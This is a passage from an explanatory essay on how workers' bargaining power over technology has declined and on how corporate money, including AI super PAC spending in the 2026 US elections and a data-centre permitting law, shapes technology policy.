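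Even that study could cover only technologies whose harms societies survived. Regulators acted on vinyl chloride after workers had died, and on leaded petrol after decades of poisoning. Ozone loss threatened the whole world, but slowly enough for scientists to measure it and governments to respond. In each case, societies had time to correct their mistakes. They would have no such time if a technology's first major accident killed nearly everyone, and no historical sample can include such an accident because nobody would have been left to record it.

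## How much leverage workers have lost over technology, and what might restore it

The chemical workers' union had already shown that it would strike over safety when American regulators tightened the limit on vinyl chloride in the 1970s. A much smaller share of workers could make that threat today. Union members made up 20.1 per cent of American employees in 1983, the first year with comparable figures, and 10.0 per cent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). The number of members fell less steeply, from 17.7 million to 14.7 million, because the workforce grew.

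### Fewer members and fewer contracts

In the United States, nearly a third of public employees are union members, but only 5.9 per cent of private employees are. In professional and technical services, which include computer systems design and scientific research, the rate is 1.3 per cent.

Even public-sector unions have lost bargaining power in ways that membership figures don't show. In March 2025, President Trump issued an order excluding 40 agencies and parts of agencies from the laws that let most federal employees bargain collectively, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Exclusions from the Federal Service Labor-Management Relations Statutes* (2026). Jacobin's *US Union Membership Actually Held Steady in 2025* reports that the order affected nearly a million workers. The official survey asks people whether they belong to a union, so it still counts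 members whose employer ignores their union.

In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bipartisan bill to restore these rights. A day later the Department of Homeland Security ended the union contract covering 47,000 airport screeners despite a court injunction, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order on “Exclusions from Federal Labor-Management Relations Programs”*. An appeals court then voided a separate order protecting thousands of other federal workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Voids Order Restoring Federal Union Contracts* (2026). Federal workers include people who inspect factories and assess new hazards. A union contract usually lets them challenge a dismissal before an arbitrator, so without one they take a bigger risk when they contradict a political appointee.

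Unions have also shrunk in most other rich countries. The table combines the American figures with others from the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage* and from the TUC, Britain's federation of unions.

| Share of employees | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Union members, United States | 20.1% (1983) | 10.0% (2025) |
| Union members, OECD average | 30% (1985) | 15% (2023/24) |
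| Employees with a collective agreement, OECD average | 47% (1985) | 33.6% (2023/24) |
| Union members, British private sector | 21.4% (1995) | 12.1% (2025) |
| Union members, British public sector | 61.3% (1995) | 48.5% (2025) |

Union membership varies widely between countries. Over 60 per cent of workers belong to unions in Sweden and Denmark, and 90 per cent in Iceland, but fewer than 5 per cent do in Colombia. In countries where unions negotiate with many employers at once, collective agreements still cover most workers, even if few of them are union members. Employers have stayed organised. The share of private-sector employees whose firm belongs to an employers' association fell only from 59 per cent in the 1980s to about 55 per cent.

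### Weaker workers or stronger monopolies

Since the early 1980s, American workers' share of national income has fallen while profits and share prices have risen. Many economists blame growing monopoly power. Stansbury and Summers (2020) argue instead, in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, that many companies had high profits to share all along, but workers lost the ability to claim their part.

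Suppose a company sells goods for $100, spends $40 on materials, and could hire its staff for $40 in a competitive labour market. Economists call the remaining $20 a rent, meaning income beyond the minimum needed to keep workers and investors in the business. A strong union might win half of it, raising pay to $50 and leaving $10 in profit. If the union disappears, pay falls to $40 and profit doubles to $20. The ratio of sales to costs, a common measure of markups, rises from 1.11 to 1.25, even though the company's prices and competitors haven't changed. Rising markups could therefore result from workers losing bargaining power instead of from stronger monopolies.

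To distinguish a loss of worker power from a rise in monopoly power, the economists estimated how much rent workers received, using the extra pay that goes with union membership, large employers and high-wage industries. Their summary, *Declining worker power versus rising monopoly power*, reports that these rents fell from 12 per cent of the net output of American non-financial companies in the early 1980s to 6 per cent in the 2010s, enough to account for the whole fall in labour's share in those companies. Industries where workers lost more rent had bigger increases in profitability, and the loss of rent predicted such changes better than market concentration did. The pay advantage of working for a large firm also shrank, which would be surprising if large firms were gaining monopoly profits and still sharing them with workers.

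The estimate depends on treating these pay differences as rents, although some of them may reflect skills that surveys don't record. The two explanations, declining worker power and monopoly, also overlap. Stansbury and Summers accept that unless firms had some market power, workers would have no rents to win, and that firms can resist their staff more easily when they are able to move abroad or automate. They make a good case that the decline of worker power is a major cause, but a weaker one that monopoly matters little.

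The best remedy depends on which explanation is right. If monopoly is the main problem, breaking up large firms should help workers as consumers and perhaps as employees. If workers' loss of power is the main problem, a break-up could leave them with a smaller rent to bargain over and no more power to claim it, and governments would do more good by rebuilding Galbraith's countervailing power. But all this evidence is about income, and a union that can win a tenth of a company's revenue may still have no say in what the company makes.

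### From the picket line to the boardroom

Hollywood's writers won some of the best-known limits on AI after about 11,500 of them went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios cannot treat AI output as source material. Doing so would have reduced the credit and pay of writers who revised it. Studios also cannot require writers to use AI, and must tell them if any material they are given came from AI. Writers can use AI if the studio agrees. The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts, and the Writers Guild of America only reserved the right to object.

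The writers had unusual advantages. Their union represented nearly everyone who wrote for the major studios, the studios negotiated together, and the actors' union joined the picket lines in July. No AI system in 2023 could have written a season of television in their place. Their contract restricted what studios did with AI but did not affect how quickly companies such as OpenAI built more capable models.

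Other unions have negotiated limits on job losses and on surveillance by AI, according to the Center for American Progress' *Workers Want To Take Control Over AI, and Unions Can Help*. Contracts mostly deal with such matters because American employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, while courts generally leave decisions about what to produce to management. A union can ask an employer to cancel a product that endangers the public, but the employer can refuse to discuss it, and the union cannot lawfully press the demand to the point of deadlock.

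British workers met similar resistance in 1976. Shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, which depended heavily on military orders and was cutting jobs, proposed about 150 alternative products, including heat pumps and hybrid engines. Management rejected the proposals.

Workers can also refuse a particular job. In the early 1970s, building labourers in New South Wales refused to work on more than forty developments that threatened parks, historic buildings or cheap housing. Local residents usually asked for these "green bans". The union's members gave up work to impose them, but they could find other jobs because Sydney was having a building boom. The bans largely ended after the union's national leaders took over the state branch. The green bans are a rare case of a union repeatedly using its leverage mainly for other people's benefit, and they depended on a labour shortage and unusual leaders.

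A seat on the board gives workers a say before a decision is final. German companies with more than 2,000 employees generally have to give workers half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The chair, whom shareholders can choose, breaks ties. Many companies with 500 to 2,000 employees must give workers a third of the seats.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, uses a change in this law to measure its effects. From August 1994, new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees no longer had to reserve a third of their board seats for workers, but older ones still did. The economists compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. To account for differences due to age alone, they made the same comparison among limited-liability companies, which the change did not affect.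 Worker directors did not raise wages or clearly alter profits, but companies that had them invested more in buildings and machinery and outsourced less.

These results count against the fear that worker directors drive away investment. They are less encouraging about whether worker directors will protect the public. Workers held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board during the years when the company fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Their presence on the board did not prevent the cheating, whether or not any director knew about it. Employees of a carmaker also have a reason to want its cars to sell.

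German workers influence technology more directly through works councils, which staff elect at each workplace. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce equipment that can monitor employees. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, which includes a case study of Deutsche Telekom, argues that such institutions encourage companies to use AI to make workers more skilled instead of replacing them.

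### Why American unions disagree about AI

Unions would have more influence if they wanted the same thing, but *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes a divided movement. Electricians, plumbers and carpenters build data centres, and other construction work has been shrinking. Excluding data centres, private non-residential construction spending in June 2026 was nearly 8 per cent lower than a year earlier. Spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July. A local branch of the electricians' union in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices.

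Building unions have therefore fought proposals to pause or slow data-centre construction. A coalition of 14 of them announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March and, in April, a labour agreement for a data-centre campus in Michigan for OpenAI and Oracle. The president of the office workers' union, however, argued in September that unions should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. The American Federation of Teachers is in between. It works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in AI. Its president appeared at the event where Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national moratorium, but afterwards declined to support one.

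Each of these unions is acting rationally. Electricians gain work from building data centres now, while office workers may later lose their jobs to the software. Union leaders answer to their own members, and some of the most powerful unions represent the builders. As a result, Mills Rodrigo argues, unions have been unable to use public opinion, although seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centres in their area.

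AI developers need larger data centres to train larger models, and they need electricians, who are scarce, to build them. If building unions refused to work on data centres, in something like the green bans, they could slow frontier AI more than almost any other group of workers. They have little reason to do so while data centres provide plenty of work and there are few alternatives.

### The people who build frontier AI

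Few AI researchers belong to a union, but their employers compete fiercely for them. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) draws on earlier research which found that a shared culture and the shortage of talent had helped AI workers organise. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

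The victory was limited, because the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. Google dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped its promise about weapons. Reis finds some evidence that AI companies have been taking on more military work with less resistance from their staff. Even when employees keep their own company out of a project, they can't end it if a competitor is willing to join.

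AI staff showed even more power in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. The board was meant to restrain the company and had a legal duty to put its mission of benefiting humanity ahead of investors' returns. Employees, many of whom held a financial stake in the company, had overruled the board. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, AI staff's leverage does not always make a company more cautious.

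Some staff have used resignation as a warning. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported a surge in public attention to the danger. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. That month, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

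When a respected safety researcher quits, the company loses their skilled work and the reassurance their presence provided, and the researcher is freer to speak. But the company may hire someone less careful, and the researcher can no longer see internal test results or object in meetings. Departures can also create a competitor. Several senior OpenAI staff who were worried about safety left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, which is now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

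The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, and the work went on without him. Scientists who stayed at the project's Chicago laboratory urged the government in June 1945 not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, and the government ignored them. Rotblat had more influence later, as a founder of the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed arms control.

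Whether to stay or leave probably depends on the job. Someone who can delay an unsafe release, or who would notice a danger that nobody else would, has a good reason to stay. The case for leaving is stronger for people who mainly make models more capable or whose presence mostly helps the company's image. Bengio's advice would have the most effect if many people followed it at once, because a company can replace one researcher much more easily than a whole team.

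Automation threatens workers' leverage. If people do all of a laboratory's research and half of them walk out, its output halves. If AI systems do 80 per cent of the work and could carry on alone, the same walkout reduces output by only 10 per cent. The loss would be larger if people still did some task that all the other work depended on, such as deciding which experiments to run. This loss of leverage is an early example of a broader problem that people fear, in which institutions stop serving people they no longer need. A laboratory with fewer employees would also have fewer people who might witness anything it wanted to hide.

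### What the proposals would change

Reformers have proposed several ways to restore workers' influence over AI. Most would improve working conditions, but their effect on catastrophic risk is much less certain.

| Proposal | Main effect | Possible effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sectoral bargaining | Common rules on pay, monitoring and job losses | Slower or more careful use of AI at work |
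| Unemployment benefits run by unions | More union members, more security for people who lose jobs | Indirect, through votes and campaigns |
| Workers on company boards | More information and a say in investment | Earlier warning, if directors look beyond jobs |
| Collective bargaining over data | Payment for writers, researchers and others | Licences that forbid dangerous uses |
| Whistleblower protection | Less fear of dismissal or lawsuits | Evidence of danger reaches regulators sooner |

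In sectoral bargaining, unions negotiate with many employers at once to set standards for every workplace in an industry or region, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* explains. No employer can then undercut the rest by treating workers worse. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* recommends sectoral bargaining because high union membership has not always been enough to protect workers from new technology.

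American employers can already bargain as a group, and many do in construction and entertainment, but they don't have to. *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining* (Rhinehart, 2026) explains that requiring employers in general to do so would take a new federal law. The main union-backed bill in Congress, the PRO Act, would ban compulsory anti-union meetings and fine employers who break labour law. Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever* says the bill would not introduce sectoral bargaining. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* supports the bill as a way to give workers countervailing power.

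States have made more progress with workers whom federal labour law doesn't cover. Massachusetts, California and Illinois have passed sectoral bargaining laws for rideshare drivers. *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement* (Block and Sachs, 2026) reports that 70,000 workers in Massachusetts won a union under this approach in spring 2026. These laws will test whether drivers join and pay for a union whose agreement benefits them even if they don't.

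For most private employees, federal law preempts state law on bargaining. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* asks Congress to lift preemption for bargaining with several employers over AI. Rhinehart warns against loosening preemption in general, because it also protects unions from hostile state governments, and Republicans fully control more states than Democrats do. A narrow exception that let states add bargaining rights but not remove them would meet much of this objection, though Congress might not keep it narrow.

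Sectoral bargaining could reduce some serious risks. If hospitals or power companies agreed on common standards with their staff, they might keep people in charge of critical systems without losing business to less careful rivals. Sectoral bargaining would have little influence on how developers train frontier models, because that is a decision about the product. It probably couldn't get developers to pause jointly either. American antitrust law exempts ordinary collective bargaining, but in 1945 the Supreme Court refused to protect a New York electricians' union that had joined with employers to keep competitors out of the market.

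Another proposal is for unions to run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would give people a reason to join even after they lose their jobs (Hertel-Fernandez 2026, *Solidarity Insurance for AI*). The OECD reports that union-linked bodies already administer unemployment benefits in every country with union membership near or above 50 per cent, except Norway. A union of unemployed people could campaign and vote, but it would have no work to withhold, so its influence would depend on responsive democratic institutions.

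*To Confront AI Monopolies, We Need Worker Power*, from the Roosevelt Institute, and *Strike while AI is hot*, from Britain's IPPR, support putting worker representatives on company boards. The IPPR paper also calls for employers to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it. The German evidence suggests that worker directors would be affordable, but not that they would protect the public. These directors might do more at an AI developer, where some employees already worry about catastrophe, if they could see safety tests and speak to a regulator.

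People who don't work at an AI company may still have data it needs. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users bargain jointly over the data that AI companies train on. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price towards zero, and whoever can collect and process the most captures most of the value.

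Suppose an AI company wants 100 similar newspaper archives that are together worth $1 billion to it. It can do without any one of them, so a newspaper that bargains alone will get very little. If all 100 negotiate together, the company could lose the full $1 billion without a deal. To bargain together, the newspapers would need an exemption from competition law or at least clear guidance, as AI developers would for a joint pause.

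Vincent and colleagues want these agreements to cover reporting and limits on how companies use the resulting AI, as well as payment. Such limits could restrict dangerous uses, but a newspaper short of money may prefer a higher fee to a stricter licence. Developers have also already collected much of the public internet and can improve models with problems that have checkable answers. The proposal looks more promising for specialised data. If only a few laboratories held the experimental results that a model would need to design viruses, their joint refusal to share them could be a major obstacle.

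Whistleblower protection bears most directly on catastrophic risk, because staff may see a dangerous test result long before anyone else. In its exit documents, OpenAI once threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped the terms after they became public in May 2024. The next month, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal activity, whereas many of the risks they feared involved nothing illegal.

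California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects some employees of frontier AI developers who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a problem by chance might not qualify. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would create federal protection and stop employers from removing it by contract.

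Broader protection would cost little compared with the other proposals, and workers wouldn't need to agree about AI or have any bargaining power. But someone must have the power to act on what they reveal, as American regulators did with vinyl chloride.

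## Whether corporate money controls technology policy

A regulator can act on a whistleblower's warning only if lawmakers have given it the power, and companies work hard to influence lawmakers. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, so rules that look like restraints often protect the companies they cover.

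### Why six companies can outorganise millions of people

Stigler listed four things an industry might want from a government: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products, and fixed prices. American dairy farmers, for example, had long sought limits on margarine. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since the board was created in 1938.

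Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a rule costs 100 million households $3 a year each and transfers the $300 million to six companies. Each company gains $50 million, so it can afford many lawyers to defend the rule. Just finding out about the rule would take a household more than $3 worth of time. Voters can't vote on the rule separately either, because they choose between candidates who also differ on taxes, schools and crime.

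Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. Farmers who owned trucks wanted high limits, while railways wanted low ones because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. States with more farm trucks allowed heavier loads, as did states where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and faced less competition from trucks.

The theory did not easily explain why Congress removed the airlines' protection in 1978 and the truckers' in 1980, even though most of the big companies had wanted to keep it. Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman had by then suggested a refinement. Politicians give an industry less than everything it wants, because at some point they would lose more by angering voters than they would gain from the industry's support. If he is right, companies do best when few voters are paying attention.

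Critics can also use the theory of capture to explain opposite corporate positions. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" because it supported regulation. Other critics say that AI companies which oppose regulation have captured the government. To avoid diagnosing capture too readily, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). An accuser should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry caused the move. Few accusations about AI policy meet all three conditions.

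### How companies influence governments

Lobbying is the most direct channel. Organisations spent about $4.4 billion lobbying the American federal government in 2024. A 2004 law let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate, and researchers at the University of Kansas calculated that the companies that had lobbied for it saved about $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. That campaign succeeded, however, and an average return would have to include the failures. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues chosen from lobbyists' own reports and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. Usually the policy did not change at all. They point out that existing policy already reflects earlier struggles, so a wealthy group may need only to defend it.

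Election spending has a similarly mixed record. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed about 40 studies of whether donations changed how members of Congress voted. About three-quarters of the results showed no significant effect in the expected direction. Donations do seem to help people get meetings. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran an experiment in which a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told randomly chosen offices that the attendees were donors, and told the rest only that they were local constituents. Attendees described as donors were more than three times as likely to meet a member of Congress or a senior aide. Such a meeting may change a clause that never gets a separate vote, and studies of votes would miss that effect.

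Companies also hire people who have worked in government. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost an average of 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew no less than before, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. People hired from industry bring its assumptions into government, but a government that hired nobody with experience of AI companies would struggle to regulate them.

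Expertise is another source of influence, because officials rely on people who understand the technology. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70 per cent of new American PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Companies can also restrict what the public knows about local projects. Developers have asked county officials to sign non-disclosure agreements about proposed data centres. The National Association of Counties' *Data center legislation surges as states shift from incentives to oversight* (2026) describes a new state law forbidding counties to sign agreements that keep such information from the public.

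The last channel of influence requires no contact with officials. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position because governments need it to invest. If companies expect a law to hurt profits, they build less, unemployment rises, and voters punish the government. This is especially relevant to AI. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, though it was only about 4 per cent of the economy. He added that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries, so the country's real dependence on this investment was smaller, though few governments would want to test that by discouraging it.

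Lobbying and election spending are the only forms of corporate influence that leave a reasonably full public record, and donors can hide some election spending by giving to non-profit groups. Studies of money therefore tend to underestimate total corporate influence. They may also overestimate the effect of the money, because a politician who helps an AI company could be doing so out of concern for jobs.

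### Do the rich get the policies they want?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure influence by its results in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes in national policy. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and recorded whether the government adopted the change within four years. They also counted how many of 43 powerful interest groups and industries were for and against each change.

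Taken alone, the views of average citizens predicted policy fairly well, but the link almost vanished when Gilens and Page included average citizens, affluent people and interest groups in the same statistical model. The model estimates how much the chance of a policy being adopted changes as one group's support goes from lowest to highest while the others' stays the same. The estimate was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, the last of which is indistinguishable from zero. The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when only a fifth of affluent people favoured it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four-fifths did.

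News reports described the finding as proof that the United States was an oligarchy. Critics replied that the two income groups usually wanted the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or about 90 per cent. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent. This gap, roughly 98 policies against 87, could easily be due to chance. Omar Bashir (2015) noted that the original model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in which policies the government adopted.

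Gilens answered that when average citizens get what they want only because richer people want it too, they have "democracy by coincidence", which would fail whenever the two groups' interests diverged. The critics show that average citizens lost less often than the headlines implied, but their wins are weak evidence of power if richer people wanted the same policies. Neither side's figures measure the influence of billionaires, since someone at the 90th income percentile is more likely to be a professional such as a dentist. Surveys also seldom ask about technical rules, on which Peltzman's version of capture predicts the most corporate influence.

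The critics' main objection does not apply to interest groups. Gilens and Page found almost no correlation between what the groups wanted and what average citizens wanted, and the correlation was slightly negative for business groups alone. This part of the result matters most for technology policy, but it has attracted much less attention than the rest.

In *Not Just Money* (2021), Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer applied a similar method to German policy questions from 1980 to 2013 and found that governments there also responded more to better-off people when opinions differed. German parties depend far less on private donations than American candidates do, so campaign money can't be the whole explanation. Other causes, such as low turnout among poorer people and the scarcity of working-class politicians, probably contribute.

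### The AI industry's money in the 2026 elections

The November 2026 US congressional elections were the first in which AI companies and investors spent heavily on both sides of the debate over regulating AI. Most of this money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial support from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports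 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the non-profit did not use the money for elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to the writer Molly White. The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a state assembly member who co-wrote New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge used federal records to calculate a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. By either total, the race accounted for more than two-fifths of the $50.7 million that Sledge found the networks had spent on primaries.

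Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had kept Bores out of Congress, but the nominee held similar views on AI safety. The side that wanted more regulation spent nearly twice as much and lost, which is hard to explain if money decides elections.

Leading the Future then became more cautious, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the industry's direct spending had gone to closely contested general election races. The largest exception was South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. The Democrat Annie Andrews, who nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline", won the seat. In the closest races, most of the Republicans supported by either network lost. On the same day, voters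 rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Election results are a poor measure of the industry's influence. A committee that backs 20 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning can expect 19 victories even if its money has no effect. Losses can also mislead, because a committee that enters difficult races will lose more often. The economist Steven Levitt (1994) compared House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, to separate the effect of money from that of candidate quality. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 prices, changed a candidate's share of the vote by less than a third of a percentage point. Money may matter more in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels.

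Spending can also scare legislators it never targets. The model for both networks was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to punish opponents and reward friends in both parties. A state legislator who sees $8 million spent against Bores might drop a bill, and that would not show up in election results. Or a legislator might conclude after November that the industry's support was a liability. To find out, researchers would have to compare which bills legislators sponsored and how they voted before and after the spending, both where legislators had reason to fear it and where they did not.

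Both networks also drew much of their money from people who expect to profit from AI. Stigler imagined an industry with a common interest, but the AI industry was divided, which gave voters some protection. Even so, the best-funded arguments about how to regulate AI came from two parts of that industry, and workers and residents near data centres had no comparable fund.

Residents did much better when they could vote on data centres directly. A ballot measure removes one obstacle in Stigler's theory, because people can decide a single question without also choosing between parties. The problems were also local and visible, such as noise, water use and electricity bills. The share of Americans opposed to nearby data centres had risen from 42 to 71 per cent in a year, according to Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). This opposition limits how fast companies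 can build, but voters who worry about water use may not be worried about catastrophic risk.

### A permitting law a month after the vote

Weeks later, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which will probably help developers build data centres faster. The Senate passed it on 19 November by 62 votes to 33. The House approved it on 1 December by 249 to 176, with the support of 46 Democrats (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). President Trump signed it on 3 December (White House, 2026, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*).

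The Act speeds up federal permits for power lines, pipelines, solar farms and other projects. It narrows environmental reviews, limits lawsuits and makes it harder for a later administration to withdraw a permit. It also directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor, said that data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under existing policy (Edwards 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*).

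Supporters and opponents disagree about what the Act does to state and local powers, which it affects in different ways. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) that the Act preempts "the few levers" that local, state and Tribal authorities have. Evergreen Action, a climate group, replies in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) that the Act helps communities judge proposals before agreeing to them.

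| Power | Position before the Act | Effect of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Approving interstate power lines | A line generally needed approval from every state it crossed | Federal regulators have more authority to approve major lines and can consider them during state reviews |
| Challenging projects that need federal permits | Residents and Tribes could comment and sue | Narrower reviews and tighter limits on lawsuits |
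| Setting electricity charges | Federal control of interstate transmission, state control of retail sales | Federal minimum rules on what large data centres pay; states can use the revenue to cut bills |
| Zoning private land | Counties and towns, within limits set by their state | Apparently unchanged, with federal technical advice on offer |

States have lost some control over power lines. Sponsors of the Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act list stronger federal "backstop" authority as a benefit in the U.S. Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper Energy*. Residents have also lost leverage over projects on federal land, which could make data centres in Utah harder to fight, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee’s bill that could make it harder to stop* (2026).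 Groetzinger (2026), in *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction*, reports that two Oregon senators, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, had held up a vote over that issue.

The broader claim about preemption looks overstated. Neither AI Now's published summary nor Edwards' account of the main provisions identifies a clause that overrides local zoning. The counties' association would have had good reason to oppose such a clause, but it joined business and labour groups in urging Congress to pass the bill (NACo, 2026) and later welcomed "key county wins". Many counties face tighter limits from their own state. NACo's *County leaders push for a voice in data center regulation authority* (2026) reports that officials in West Virginia and Texas have little power to regulate data centres, although residents hold them responsible for the results.

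The Act is therefore an imperfect example of Congress defying voters. Most of the ballot measures concerned whether to allow data centres, whereas BAAJA mainly concerns how quickly companies can build energy infrastructure and who pays for it. Many Democrats who won in November had promised to make data centres pay. Renewable energy companies wanted the Act as much as AI companies did, and unions are divided over data centres. A coalition this broad could have passed the Act without money from AI super PACs.

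The way Congress passed it is more troubling. The sponsors released a revised text on 7 November, four days after the election, and twelve days later the Senate approved the bill, which was nearly 500 pages long. According to KIRO 7's *New legislation would allow data centers on public land* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell complained that it had received no hearings and no committee markup, the session at which members amend a bill line by line. Blum notes that the bill had less chance of passing in the new year, when Democrats would control Congress. The restriction on withdrawing permits also makes decisions harder to reverse, which protects a badly planned data centre as much as it protects a wind farm from a hostile president.

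On the day Trump signed the Act, the Senate passed a second bill that would weaken one of the Act's main promises. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the bill, S. 5848, would exempt data centres that mainly provide communications services from paying for some grid upgrades. The environmental law group Earthjustice thinks the exemption might cover cloud computing and services such as ChatGPT and Claude, but says its effect is uncertain. No senator objected, so there was no recorded vote. The House planned to consider the bill the following week.

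This sequence fits Peltzman's refinement well. Lawmakers made data centres pay when the public was watching, and a possible exemption then went through the Senate in a technical amendment. But the pattern is only suggestive, because Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence that the industry asked for the wording and that lawmakers adopted it because the industry asked.

### How industry changed the state AI laws

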